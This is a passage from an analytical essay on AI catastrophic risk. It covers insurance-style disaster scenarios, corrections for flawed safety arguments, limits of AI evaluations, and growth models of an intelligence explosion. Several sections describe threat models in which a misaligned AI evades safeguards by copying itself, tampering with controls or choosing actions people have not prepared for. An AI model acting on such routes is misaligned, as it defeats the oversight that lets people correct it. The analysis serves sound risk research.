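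The scenarios are modeled on the Atlanta car bomb exercise and have to be about as specific. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, then leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars, in which 5,000 people then travel. That figure is specific enough for an underwriter to use. A scenario should also include at least one point where a different action would have prevented the disaster, so that it also serves as a prevention plan. In the subway case, security agencies could monitor the laboratories where someone might make the nerve agent.

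Carpenter and colleagues want the people who write disaster scenarios to be different from the people who estimate how likely they are. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster vivid is badly placed to judge that it will almost certainly never happen. If underwriters are sceptical, the process can lower people's estimates as well as raise them. The paper also warns regulators against banning a technology merely because a war game led to the end of the world.

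The underwriters' estimates are still hard to check, because the catastrophes haven't happened. Carpenter and colleagues treat the underwriters' mistakes as random errors that average out to zero. That seems generous, because underwriters who share a wrong assumption about AI will all be wrong in the same direction, and asking more underwriters won't help. Writers have blind spots too, and tend to produce variations on disasters they have already heard of.

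The formula also assumes that events are independent, but one newly discovered software flaw can set off a series of attacks, and a power failure can disrupt financial markets. Carpenter and colleagues think their model can accommodate such links. A harder problem is that a misaligned AI might find out which actions people have prepared for and choose a different one. Keeping some scenarios secret would make this more difficult, but underwriters and governments would then learn less from one another.

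Writing scenarios is still useful, since every good one gives somebody a chance to prepare. But nobody can tell from the number already written how many are missing. According to the paper, people who speculate diligently may even underestimate what they have missed.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Suppose that an analyst completes the table anyway and concludes that the risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why nobody should take that figure at face value. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the analyst's argument is sound. Then

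$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of catastrophe if the report contains no serious mistake.

Say the report puts this at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then a catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

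$10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6}$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so a more impressive calculation would barely change it. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of probabilities below $10^{-40}$ in connection with collider experiments. Put that into the formula in place of one in a billion and the answer is still about one in a million.

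A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Experts make serious mistakes even when lives depend on the answer. The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 yielded 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8 megatons because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

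Ord and colleagues also examine the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. An analysis that formed a key part of its safety report put the risk of a planet-destroying accident below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about thirty steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing one. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. The argument had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion that the risk was low still held.

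The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, which is also the hardest term to estimate. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* suggests that when a model may be flawed, people should move back towards what they believed before they saw it. If an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance, the possibility of a flaw pulls the figure back towards 50 per cent. In a lottery with a billion players, any one player's chance stays at one in a billion even if the model is wrong, because nobody had a reason to favour that player before seeing the model. For AI, people disagree about which prior belief to return to. Someone who starts from the long record of technologies that didn't destroy civilisation will choose a far lower probability of catastrophe than someone who starts from the fact that no earlier technology could outthink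 its makers.

In one respect, the formula matters less for AI than for colliders, because *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny", and the correction hardly changes a figure like 10 per cent. The correction also applies to very high probabilities, so anyone who is 99.99 per cent certain of doom should become less certain.

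The possibility that an argument is flawed matters a great deal for claims of safety. Suppose a developer says its new system meets the aviation standard of one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is about 1 in 10,000, however low the developer's own estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend using several independent arguments, so that if one fails, the others may still hold. Physicists did this for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that such black holes would evaporate, that any that did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge, and that dense stars would already have been destroyed if stable black holes were dangerous. Arguments for the safety of an AI system are harder to make independent, because many of them rely on the system behaving in use as it did in tests.

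### What theory and testing can miss

Ziosi and colleagues report that AI developers tend to set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a system needs stronger safeguards, and then test whether a new model has reached them. Developers base these tests on a list of possible harms, and mostly don't multiply probability by severity. Many also ask only how much risk a model adds to some baseline, such as a competitor's model. If everyone does this, each release can look harmless while the total risk keeps rising.

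*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that tests of this kind can establish the minimum a system is capable of, but not the maximum. In one cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of memory errors of a common type. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

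Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators can't investigate an ability that hasn't occurred to them, and that AI systems may have very different abilities from people because they learn so differently. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological dangers that no biologist has thought of. This is less of a problem for misuse, since evaluators only have to find what attackers could find. But a misaligned system acting on its own might use abilities that neither group knows about. Barnett and Thiergart call these limits fundamental only for methods that judge a system by its behaviour.

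Theory might offer a safer way to investigate these risks, because no one has to build anything dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) considers the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. The paper examines what a mathematical model would have to include to be of any use in evaluating the argument for this hypothesis, but doesn't try to settle whether the hypothesis is true.

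They compare this to a dispute about a rocket. Bob thinks that Alice's rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon will have moved. A model can be crude and still help to settle the matter, but not if the Moon stands still in it. By the same reasoning, Kovarik and colleagues arrive at several requirements for a model of extinction from AI:

- Things people care about, such as happiness and harm, cannot be simple built-in labels. An agent that chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" is uninformative.
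- The agent must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything around it.
- Human extinction must be a possible outcome.
- The agent needs some way round its restrictions. It might persuade other agents to act for it, copy itself, tamper with the safeguards or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

The modeller must also try to represent the real world with some accuracy. For a rigorous conclusion, experts must be able to find a strategy for the agent and prove that it is close to the best. They can do this for toy problems and some forms of poker, which lack most of the other features. The real world has all of those features, but nobody can prove which strategy is best in it. Each requirement makes the mathematics harder, so a model detailed enough to be informative may be too complicated to solve. Direct experiments would require building the kind of system that might be dangerous.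 Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that extinction by AI may be "invisible" to current scientific methods.

They say "may" because they haven't proved that no solvable model could meet all the requirements, and they think that splitting the question into smaller ones might work. If they are right, people who believe in the danger could not demonstrate it, and a developer could not show that it is absent.

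People can also include an event in a risk analysis and still be surprised by it because they gave it a probability of practically zero. Lee and colleagues model a decision-maker in an unchanging environment who thinks an event is impossible and underestimates how bad it would be. These distortions can change which choice looks best when there are three possible states of the world and two decisions to make, but not when there is only one decision or only two states.

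More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Lee and colleagues prove that the error from having too few observations shrinks to zero over time, but that under certain conditions the error from distorted perception never falls below a minimum. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilograms light, weighing yourself every day averages out the random variation but still leaves the result two kilograms too low.

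The proof about three states shows that misperception can lead to bad decisions, but doesn't show how often it does. *Position* relies on a version of this result to claim that black swans are inevitable, but the claim doesn't follow from it. The evidence from people is also mixed. In the insurance example that Lee and colleagues give, most people would pay $15 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000, although the expected loss is $10. If anything, they take a rare loss too seriously. The paper's main historical example is the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers in 2008. Lee and colleagues say that only investors' perceptions changed during its last 72 hours, but a bank can fail because its lenders believe it will, so a change in their beliefs is a change in the bank's environment.

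### Does the argument prove too much?

A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still object that every technology has harms nobody has imagined. The people who installed the first electric lights could not have listed everything that might go wrong with electricity, and the same is true of X-rays, container ships and the internet. If the possibility of unimagined harms were a good reason to stop a technology, it would have been a good reason to stop all of these. The effects nobody has imagined could just as well include benefits, such as a use of AI that prevents a catastrophe.

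The sceptic can add that the claim is impossible to test. Ten years without such an event don't refute it, because the event may still be coming, and a successful prediction can't confirm it, because a harm that someone has predicted is no longer unimagined. People who then assign the blank row a 1 per cent chance of human extinction get an enormous expected loss based only on their own ignorance.

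Ord and colleagues address a similar objection, that their reasoning would forbid anyone to drop a pencil. They reply that a dropped pencil has no plausible way to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as dangerous and the two risks cancel out. There are plausible ways AI could do so, such as through an agent that pursues the wrong goal and resists correction. But somebody has already imagined those, so they belong in the middle row. The reply therefore justifies worrying about the dangers people can describe, but supports worrying about the rest only indirectly.

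*Big Bang, Low Bar* has the same difficulty. It defends rough expert judgement by comparing AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the launch in 1986. This is a good answer to anyone who demands exact probabilities, but the engineers were worried about a particular set of rubber seals in cold weather, not a danger they couldn't name.

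The claim that general AI could cause disasters that are hard to anticipate can be tested, at least in part. Ord and colleagues recommend checking a theory of rare disasters against smaller and more common ones. For AI, researchers could publish a list of expected incidents every January and count in December how many of the year's actual incidents were missing from it. If the lists included nearly all of them year after year, the claim would look weaker.

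There is even a formula for this, and by coincidence it comes from Turing and Good. In 1953 Good published a method, which he credited to Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen before:

$P(\text{new kind}) \approx n_1 / N$

Here $N$ is the number of observations so far and $n_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If a database held 200 AI incidents and 30 kinds of incident appeared only once, the chance that the next would be of a new kind would be about 15 per cent. The method assumes that incidents are a random sample from an unchanging source, which isn't true while the technology keeps changing. It also doesn't estimate how bad the new kind would be. Still, it makes part of a seemingly untestable claim measurable.

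The other reply to the sceptic is that AI differs from earlier technologies in its generality, its autonomy and its speed.

Generality widens the range of possible events. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) describes general-purpose systems as doubly uncertain because people know neither what effects they will have nor how likely those effects are. A drug has a dose and an intended patient, whereas a general AI could be used in almost any office, laboratory or army. Generality is a reason to expect more surprises, but not worse ones. Electricity was also general, and its unforeseen harms were mostly local enough for people to fix.

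Autonomy is a better reason to expect ordinary risk analysis to miss such events. Unlike electricity, a capable agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to look for gaps in safety regulations, and if it knew what people were prepared for, it would tend to choose something else. An event would then become more likely because nobody had imagined it, which is not true of fires or floods. Criminals and terrorists also exploit gaps, and insurers have learned to cope with them reasonably well, but these attackers plan with human abilities. If AI systems learn coercive strategies from human writing, as Sornette and colleagues argue, the systems' methods may turn out to be familiar, which weakens the argument from autonomy somewhat. The argument also applies only to a system that is misaligned and good enough at planning to find what people have missed.

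Failing to imagine a harm does more damage when the harm comes quickly, although speed doesn't make it any harder to imagine. Most of the sceptic's examples turned out well because, as with the ozone layer, the surprises came slowly or did limited damage, and people learned from them. A fast enough harm would leave people no chance to learn and correct their mistakes.

The sceptic is therefore right that a blank row proves nothing by itself. It becomes worrying if an AI system has a reason to search it for options and can act on what it finds before anyone responds. Both conditions concern what AI systems can do and how quickly they improve, so evidence can count for or against them.

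## What growth models say about a sudden rise in capability

Companies that build AI systems already use them to write code and run experiments for the next generation of systems. If AI did most of this work, each improvement could speed up the next. I. J. Good called this an intelligence explosion and described it without numbers. Economists and philosophers have since written equations for it, and in 2025 and 2026 several groups tried to fit those equations to data.

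### How the loop would run

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop that needs no new chips. AI systems take over research tasks, which in effect gives an AI company a larger research staff. That staff finds better algorithms, training methods and data. The next AI systems are more capable or need less computing power, so the same chips support a better or larger staff. A loop that depended on new chip factories would be much slower, because companies need years to build a factory but can start using a better program almost at once.

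The automated staff could be equivalent to millions of human researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, which the paper treats as one researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. The paper allows for an error of a factor of ten either way. It also assumes that an expert-level system would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems do. If it had to generate many more tokens for each problem, the number of researchers would be smaller.

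### From the loop to an equation

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most recent models of this loop share:

$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$

Here $A$ is some measure of how good AI systems are, $k$ sets the overall speed, and $r$ is how strongly $A$ feeds back into its own growth. Doubling $A$ multiplies its speed of growth by $2^r$, so each doubling takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before.

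When $r = 1$, every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. When $r$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When $r$ is 1.5, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 2.

The exact condition comes from adding up the time that each small gain takes. A gain of $dA$ takes $dA$ divided by the speed of growth, so the time needed to climb from a starting level $A_0$ to infinity is

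$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{kA^r} = \frac{A_0^{1-r}}{k(r-1)}$

The right-hand side holds only if $r$ is greater than 1. Otherwise, the integral is infinite and $A$ never reaches infinity. Ord points out that the same test works for any rule that links the speed of growth to $A$, and that some rules give results the usual equation doesn't produce. For example, if the speed is $A \log A$, growth is faster than any exponential but still never reaches infinity. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as their number rose.

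The table compares three rules, with $k = 1$ and $A$ starting at $e$, or about 2.7.

| Speed of growth | Time to reach a million | Time to reach a trillion | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 12.8 | 26.6 | Never |
| $A \log A$ | 2.6 | 3.3 | Never |
| $A^{1.5}$ | 1.211 | 1.213 | 1.213 |

With $r = 1.5$, $A$ is only 88 after one unit of time, then passes a million in the next 0.21. A trend line drawn through the early values would be badly wrong. A rise can be very sudden even without a vertical asymptote, a point where the curve goes to infinity. In the middle row, which has none, $A$ reaches a million in about a fifth of the time that exponential growth takes, which should also worry anyone who has to respond.

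Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. By the date of the asymptote, something the equation leaves out, such as a physical limit, must have taken over. The model can still describe well what happens before then.

### Why infinity needs ever shorter rounds

The equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI systems improve in rounds. Researchers have to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and proves that growth can reach infinity only if the generation time approaches zero.

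The proof is short. Suppose that no round can take less than a day. At most 365 rounds then fit into a year, and each one raises $A$ by a finite amount, so $A$ is still finite at the end of the year. To reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds have to fit in before it. With $T_n$ for the length of round $n$ and $\Delta A_n$ for the gain it brings, growth has a vertical asymptote exactly when

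$\sum T_n$ is finite and $\sum \Delta A_n$ is infinite.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computers do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The computers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years they have completed infinitely many doublings.

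Real generation times probably can't shrink like that. Ord notes that engineers need decades to design a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines, and that better pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but those tools contribute only a small part of its research ability, so the gains would soon run out.

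Even if capability cannot become infinite, it can still grow very fast. Suppose that $A$ starts at 2 and that each round takes three months and adds $A^2$ to $A$. The next four values are 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, so $A$ passes three million within a year, although the generation time never changes. Nobody has evidence that AI would improve by this rule, but it shows that a fixed generation time does not guarantee a manageable pace.

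Ord finds a less extreme course plausible. Progress starts out exponential, at the speed of human research. It accelerates as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, settles into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence, because data runs short or because chips or algorithms can't be improved further. Ord considers a tenfold speedup in research dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changes, because it would produce a decade of progress every year.

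People could know exactly what kind of acceleration to look for and still fail to anticipate it. Measurements over a limited period can't show whether growth is heading for an asymptote, because that depends on how $A$ behaves at levels it has not reached. Close to the threshold, small differences in the returns also lead to very different outcomes, and the available measures of AI ability are rough.

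### Two numbers with the same threshold

To apply the equation, researchers need a value for the exponent. They usually start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$

In this version, $A$ is the efficiency of AI software, $L$ is the amount of research labour and $\delta$ is how productive that labour is. The parameter $\lambda$ measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The parameter $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones.

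If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling its efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers, so $L$ is proportional to $A$. Substituting this into Jones's model gives Ord's exponent:

$r = 1 + \lambda - \beta$

Economists more often report the returns to research effort, which is $\lambda / \beta$. If the returns are 2, doubling the research input eventually multiplies efficiency by four. The returns and the exponent in the growth equation both exceed 1 when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, but they are different quantities, and several papers use the letter $r$ for both. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the returns are 2 but the exponent is only 1.3, so using 2 as the exponent would predict a much faster acceleration than the data support.

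### What the estimates say

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated the returns to research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort and compared its growth with estimates of growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1, but the ranges are wide. The 90 per cent range for computer vision is 0.73 to 2.09, and only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

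Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the research behind them. Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget. The growth rates they give for it imply returns of about 0.96, just below the threshold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had earlier estimated returns between 1 and 4, and concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

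Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly progress might accelerate after full automation. Averaged across the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.39}$, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long.
2. The growth rate becomes ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings, which the paper rounds up to nine.
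3. At today's pace, software improvements double training efficiency every 4.5 months.
4. Nine doublings therefore take $4.5 \times (1 - 0.76^9)/(1 - 0.76)$, or about 17 months.

At that point, AI systems would make a year's worth of today's progress in about five weeks. The calculation leaves out any shortage of chips or data, and some of its numbers are unusual. A $\lambda$ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas Jones's model normally assumes that researchers get in one another's way. If $\lambda$ were 1 and the returns stayed the same, reaching the tenfold pace would take about 23 months, which is not much longer than in the original calculation. But the ninth doubling in the original calculation takes only about 15 days, and infinitely many doublings would take less than 19 months, so the last part of the calculation depends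 on the very short rounds that Ord thinks unlikely.

All of this assumes that AI already does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the self-improvement loop can already sustain itself while people still do much of the research. In the paper's rough calibration, companies have had to triple their research effort each year to triple the efficiency of their algorithms. For that pace to continue without more people or chips, a threefold gain in efficiency would have to make research three times as productive.

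A threefold gain in efficiency raises AI systems by about seven points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI ability. For the feedback loop between better AI and faster research to sustain an acceleration, each point would therefore have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports that each point adds around 9 per cent, so seven points slightly less than double productivity. The loop is too weak to sustain an acceleration, but they find ample evidence that it is getting stronger. Engineers' reports are weak evidence for either conclusion, since people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

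Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that Jones's model treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much AI can do on those tasks with a given number of chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to be spread across more tasks. A self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both.

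Tadepalli's best estimate is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, but only 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49 per cent of the time. This figure is the share of simulations drawn from ranges that span the published evidence, and different ranges would have given a different share. Tadepalli says explicitly that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Published estimates of the rate of progress in efficiency differ by a factor of ten. No simulation in the fifth with the slowest progress in efficiency produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest.

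The model also leaves out the chips that experiments need and assumes that AI never does every task, so its result can't be used as the probability of the 17-month acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe. The estimates in all these papers are close enough to the threshold that modest errors in the data could put them on the other side of it.

### Harder ideas and scarce chips

In farming, drug development and computer hardware, companies have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. The same may happen in AI research. The models already include this effect as $\beta$, so it doesn't refute them, but it could mean the estimated returns are too high.

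Growth in computing power may well have inflated the estimates of software progress. Chips became far more plentiful during the years the estimates cover, and some algorithms pay off only at large scale. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of that was independent of scale. If researchers had been stuck with the chips of 2012, most of the gain might never have appeared. This is a serious reason for caution in applying the estimates to a software explosion, which would run on a nearly fixed stock of chips.

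Other errors make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates ignore improvements made after pretraining, which have mattered a great deal in recent years. And if one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, better AI systems would add more than expected from their number alone.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined whether more research labour can make up for a shortage of chips. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024, as wages rose and computing became cheaper. An elasticity above 1 means that labour can replace computing fairly easily, for instance through better-planned experiments. If it is below 1, the supply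 of chips limits research progress, however many researchers are added.

Two measures of computing resources gave opposite results. With raw computing power, the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips was 2.58, so labour could replace chips. But the largest models had grown enormously, and so had the cost of testing an idea at close to full size. With the number of such tests a company could afford, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace chips at all.

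The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company in every year used three times as much computing for training as for research, based on one reported ratio from OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development computing for final training runs that year. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if the true ratio changed much over the decade, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

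A sudden rise in capability depends mainly on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. Researchers already extrapolate from very small experiments, and AI might learn to do this better. More efficient algorithms alone don't let a company run more full-size tests, because they reduce the compute needed for research and for training in the same proportion.

Ho and Whitfill also consider an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but computing accounts for two thirds of research effort. This cuts all their estimates of the returns by a factor of three, to below 1, so the explosion does not last.

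An essay on the same question, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, works through a stricter formula in which chips do set a ceiling. With equal weight on computing $K$ and labour $L$, research effort is

$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{-0.2} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-0.2}\right)^{-5}$

If both start at 1, $F$ is 1. As $L$ grows without limit, the second term vanishes and $F$ approaches $2^5$, or 32. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would therefore speed up progress only about thirtyfold. Economists use this kind of result to argue against an explosion. It is a good argument against endless acceleration, but it still allows what is now a year of progress to happen in about twelve days.

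The shortage of chips is the strongest objection to a loop that keeps accelerating on its own, though it is a much weaker objection to one large jump in speed.

### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Language models have learned mostly from internet text, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there won't be enough new text to sustain even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have worked around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers are right. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI system can change some code, run it and measure the result. It works less well in biology, where a test may need living cells and several weeks. A shortage of data might therefore hold back many of the abilities people care about while still allowing AI research to accelerate.

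Some research tasks may also resist automation. Suppose that AI does nine tenths of the tasks instantly and people do the rest. If more work on one task can't make up for less on another, the researchers can all move to the remaining tenth, and research goes at most ten times as fast. Tadepalli's model lets tasks make up for one another to some extent, which raises this ceiling to about 370 times. In both cases the ceiling rises as AI takes over more of the remaining tasks, so the important question is how quickly it does so.

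Tadepalli estimates how much work AI takes over as the length of the tasks it can complete grows. Each time that length doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. The estimate comes from 96 tasks, mostly in software and research, and assumes that a task is hard for AI because it takes people a long time. That seems doubtful for a task such as choosing which problem to work on, because the time it takes may range from an afternoon for an experienced scientist to a whole career for a poor one. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite such bottlenecks, but they have no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

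Uneven automation could also produce a spurt of progress that soon ends. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total cost is the sum of the costs of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two cost the same at first, making one free halves the total. The early gains would look like the start of an explosion, but progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

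The most obvious lower limit on the generation time is the length of a training run, which can be three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model several times without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient methods shorten the training needed for a given ability. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go. Some steps also have to happen in order. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many first-rate researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish. Jones's model has no such limit. Economists have tested it on economies that grow by a few per cent a year, so its predictions deserve little trust when research effort grows a thousandfold.

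### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the idea that self-improving AI would go through a sustained period of accelerating growth in general intelligence and end up far beyond human ability. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence, and thinks its best-known defenders, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, have not supplied it. For example, Chalmers's argument depends mostly on the premise that a more intelligent system will be proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, and there is little evidence for that premise.

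Thorstad also gives three reasons to expect growth to slow: ideas get harder to find, any single bottleneck can hold up the rest, and hardware faces physical limits. The newer models are attempts to quantify the first two. Their results are less favourable to Thorstad than one might have expected in 2024, but they don't refute the argument. With returns so close to 1, anyone who says an explosion is likely still has the burden of proof.

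Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. The ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen in roughly a straight line. Ord reasonably replies that the Elo rating, the usual measure of strength in chess, is a logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially depends on the choice of scale, which nobody has settled. According to Ord, whether growth has a vertical asymptote doesn't depend on that choice in the same way, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

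Even if Thorstad is right to doubt the singularity hypothesis, sudden harm could still occur. A speedup that made research ten times as fast for a year and then faded would not be sustained growth in Thorstad's sense, but it would be over before most legislatures had passed a law about it.

### Gradual, rapid or held back

People argued about the speed of such a "takeoff" long before they had any data. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it online. Yudkowsky thought that a single project could improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind, a scenario nicknamed "FOOM". Hanson replied that useful abilities come from many separate innovations, which different firms develop and then trade or copy, so no one project would get that far ahead. Bostrom later defined a fast takeoff as one that goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes to days,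 a moderate one in months to years, and a slow one in decades or more.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* sorts current opinion into three positions. In the gradual view, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano set out in 2018, AI will speed up research a little before it speeds it up a lot, and weaker systems will have changed the world before the strongest arrive. In the rapid view, automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps before outsiders notice. In the persistent-bottleneck view, a decade or more could separate AI that can do all AI research from AI that is far better than people at nearly everything.

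A "gradual" takeoff can still be fast. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. At growth of about 3 per cent a year, doubling takes more than twenty years. The 17-month acceleration would count as moderate by Bostrom's definition and includes no sudden jump, so someone who expects a gradual takeoff could accept most of it. People who expect bottlenecks would disagree more sharply, largely over the limits that the calculation leaves out, such as the need for experiments and tasks that are hard to automate.

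An estimate from computer chess gives the bottleneck view some support. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns there at 0.83, low enough for an acceleration to fade. But Tadepalli calculates a range of 0.53 to 1.12 from their reported error, which doesn't rule out returns above 1.

More automation in AI laboratories won't by itself show whether capability is about to rise suddenly. If ideas are getting harder to find, companies may need AI to do more of the research just to maintain the current pace. Faster improvement with the same chips and staff would be more useful evidence, but outsiders can't easily measure it.

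### Inside the laboratory and outside it

A sharp rise in $A$ does not by itself change people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it to do other useful work. The feedback loop requires only narrow abilities. AI could therefore become excellent at making its own training cheaper, and at other tasks whose answers are easy to check, while improving much more slowly at running a hospital. The paper cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

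Even AI that was better than people at everything would have to wait for laboratory experiments, new supply chains and regulators. Chan and colleagues accept that this might give society more time. But these delays often slow defence more than attack. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine against it, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to people one at a time.

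Slow adoption protects people mainly from harms that come through adoption, such as mass unemployment. A misaligned agent inside an AI company, or a small group with early access to a powerful system, could attack the computers of hospitals and banks that had never bought the AI. For these harms, the relevant speed is how fast AI improves inside the laboratory, which may be hard for outsiders to see.

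Ord adds that faster research would probably speed up the development of dangerous abilities more than it would speed up safety research or public debate. Larger jumps between successive systems would also remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of systems in between. In the inequality for sudden harm, acceleration shortens the time before the harm but barely changes the time people need to notice, decide and act. If AI research ran at ten times its present pace, then during a three-month safety review the field would make as much progress as it now makes in two and a half years.

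## Whether AI progress has come in jumps and whether forecasters foresaw it

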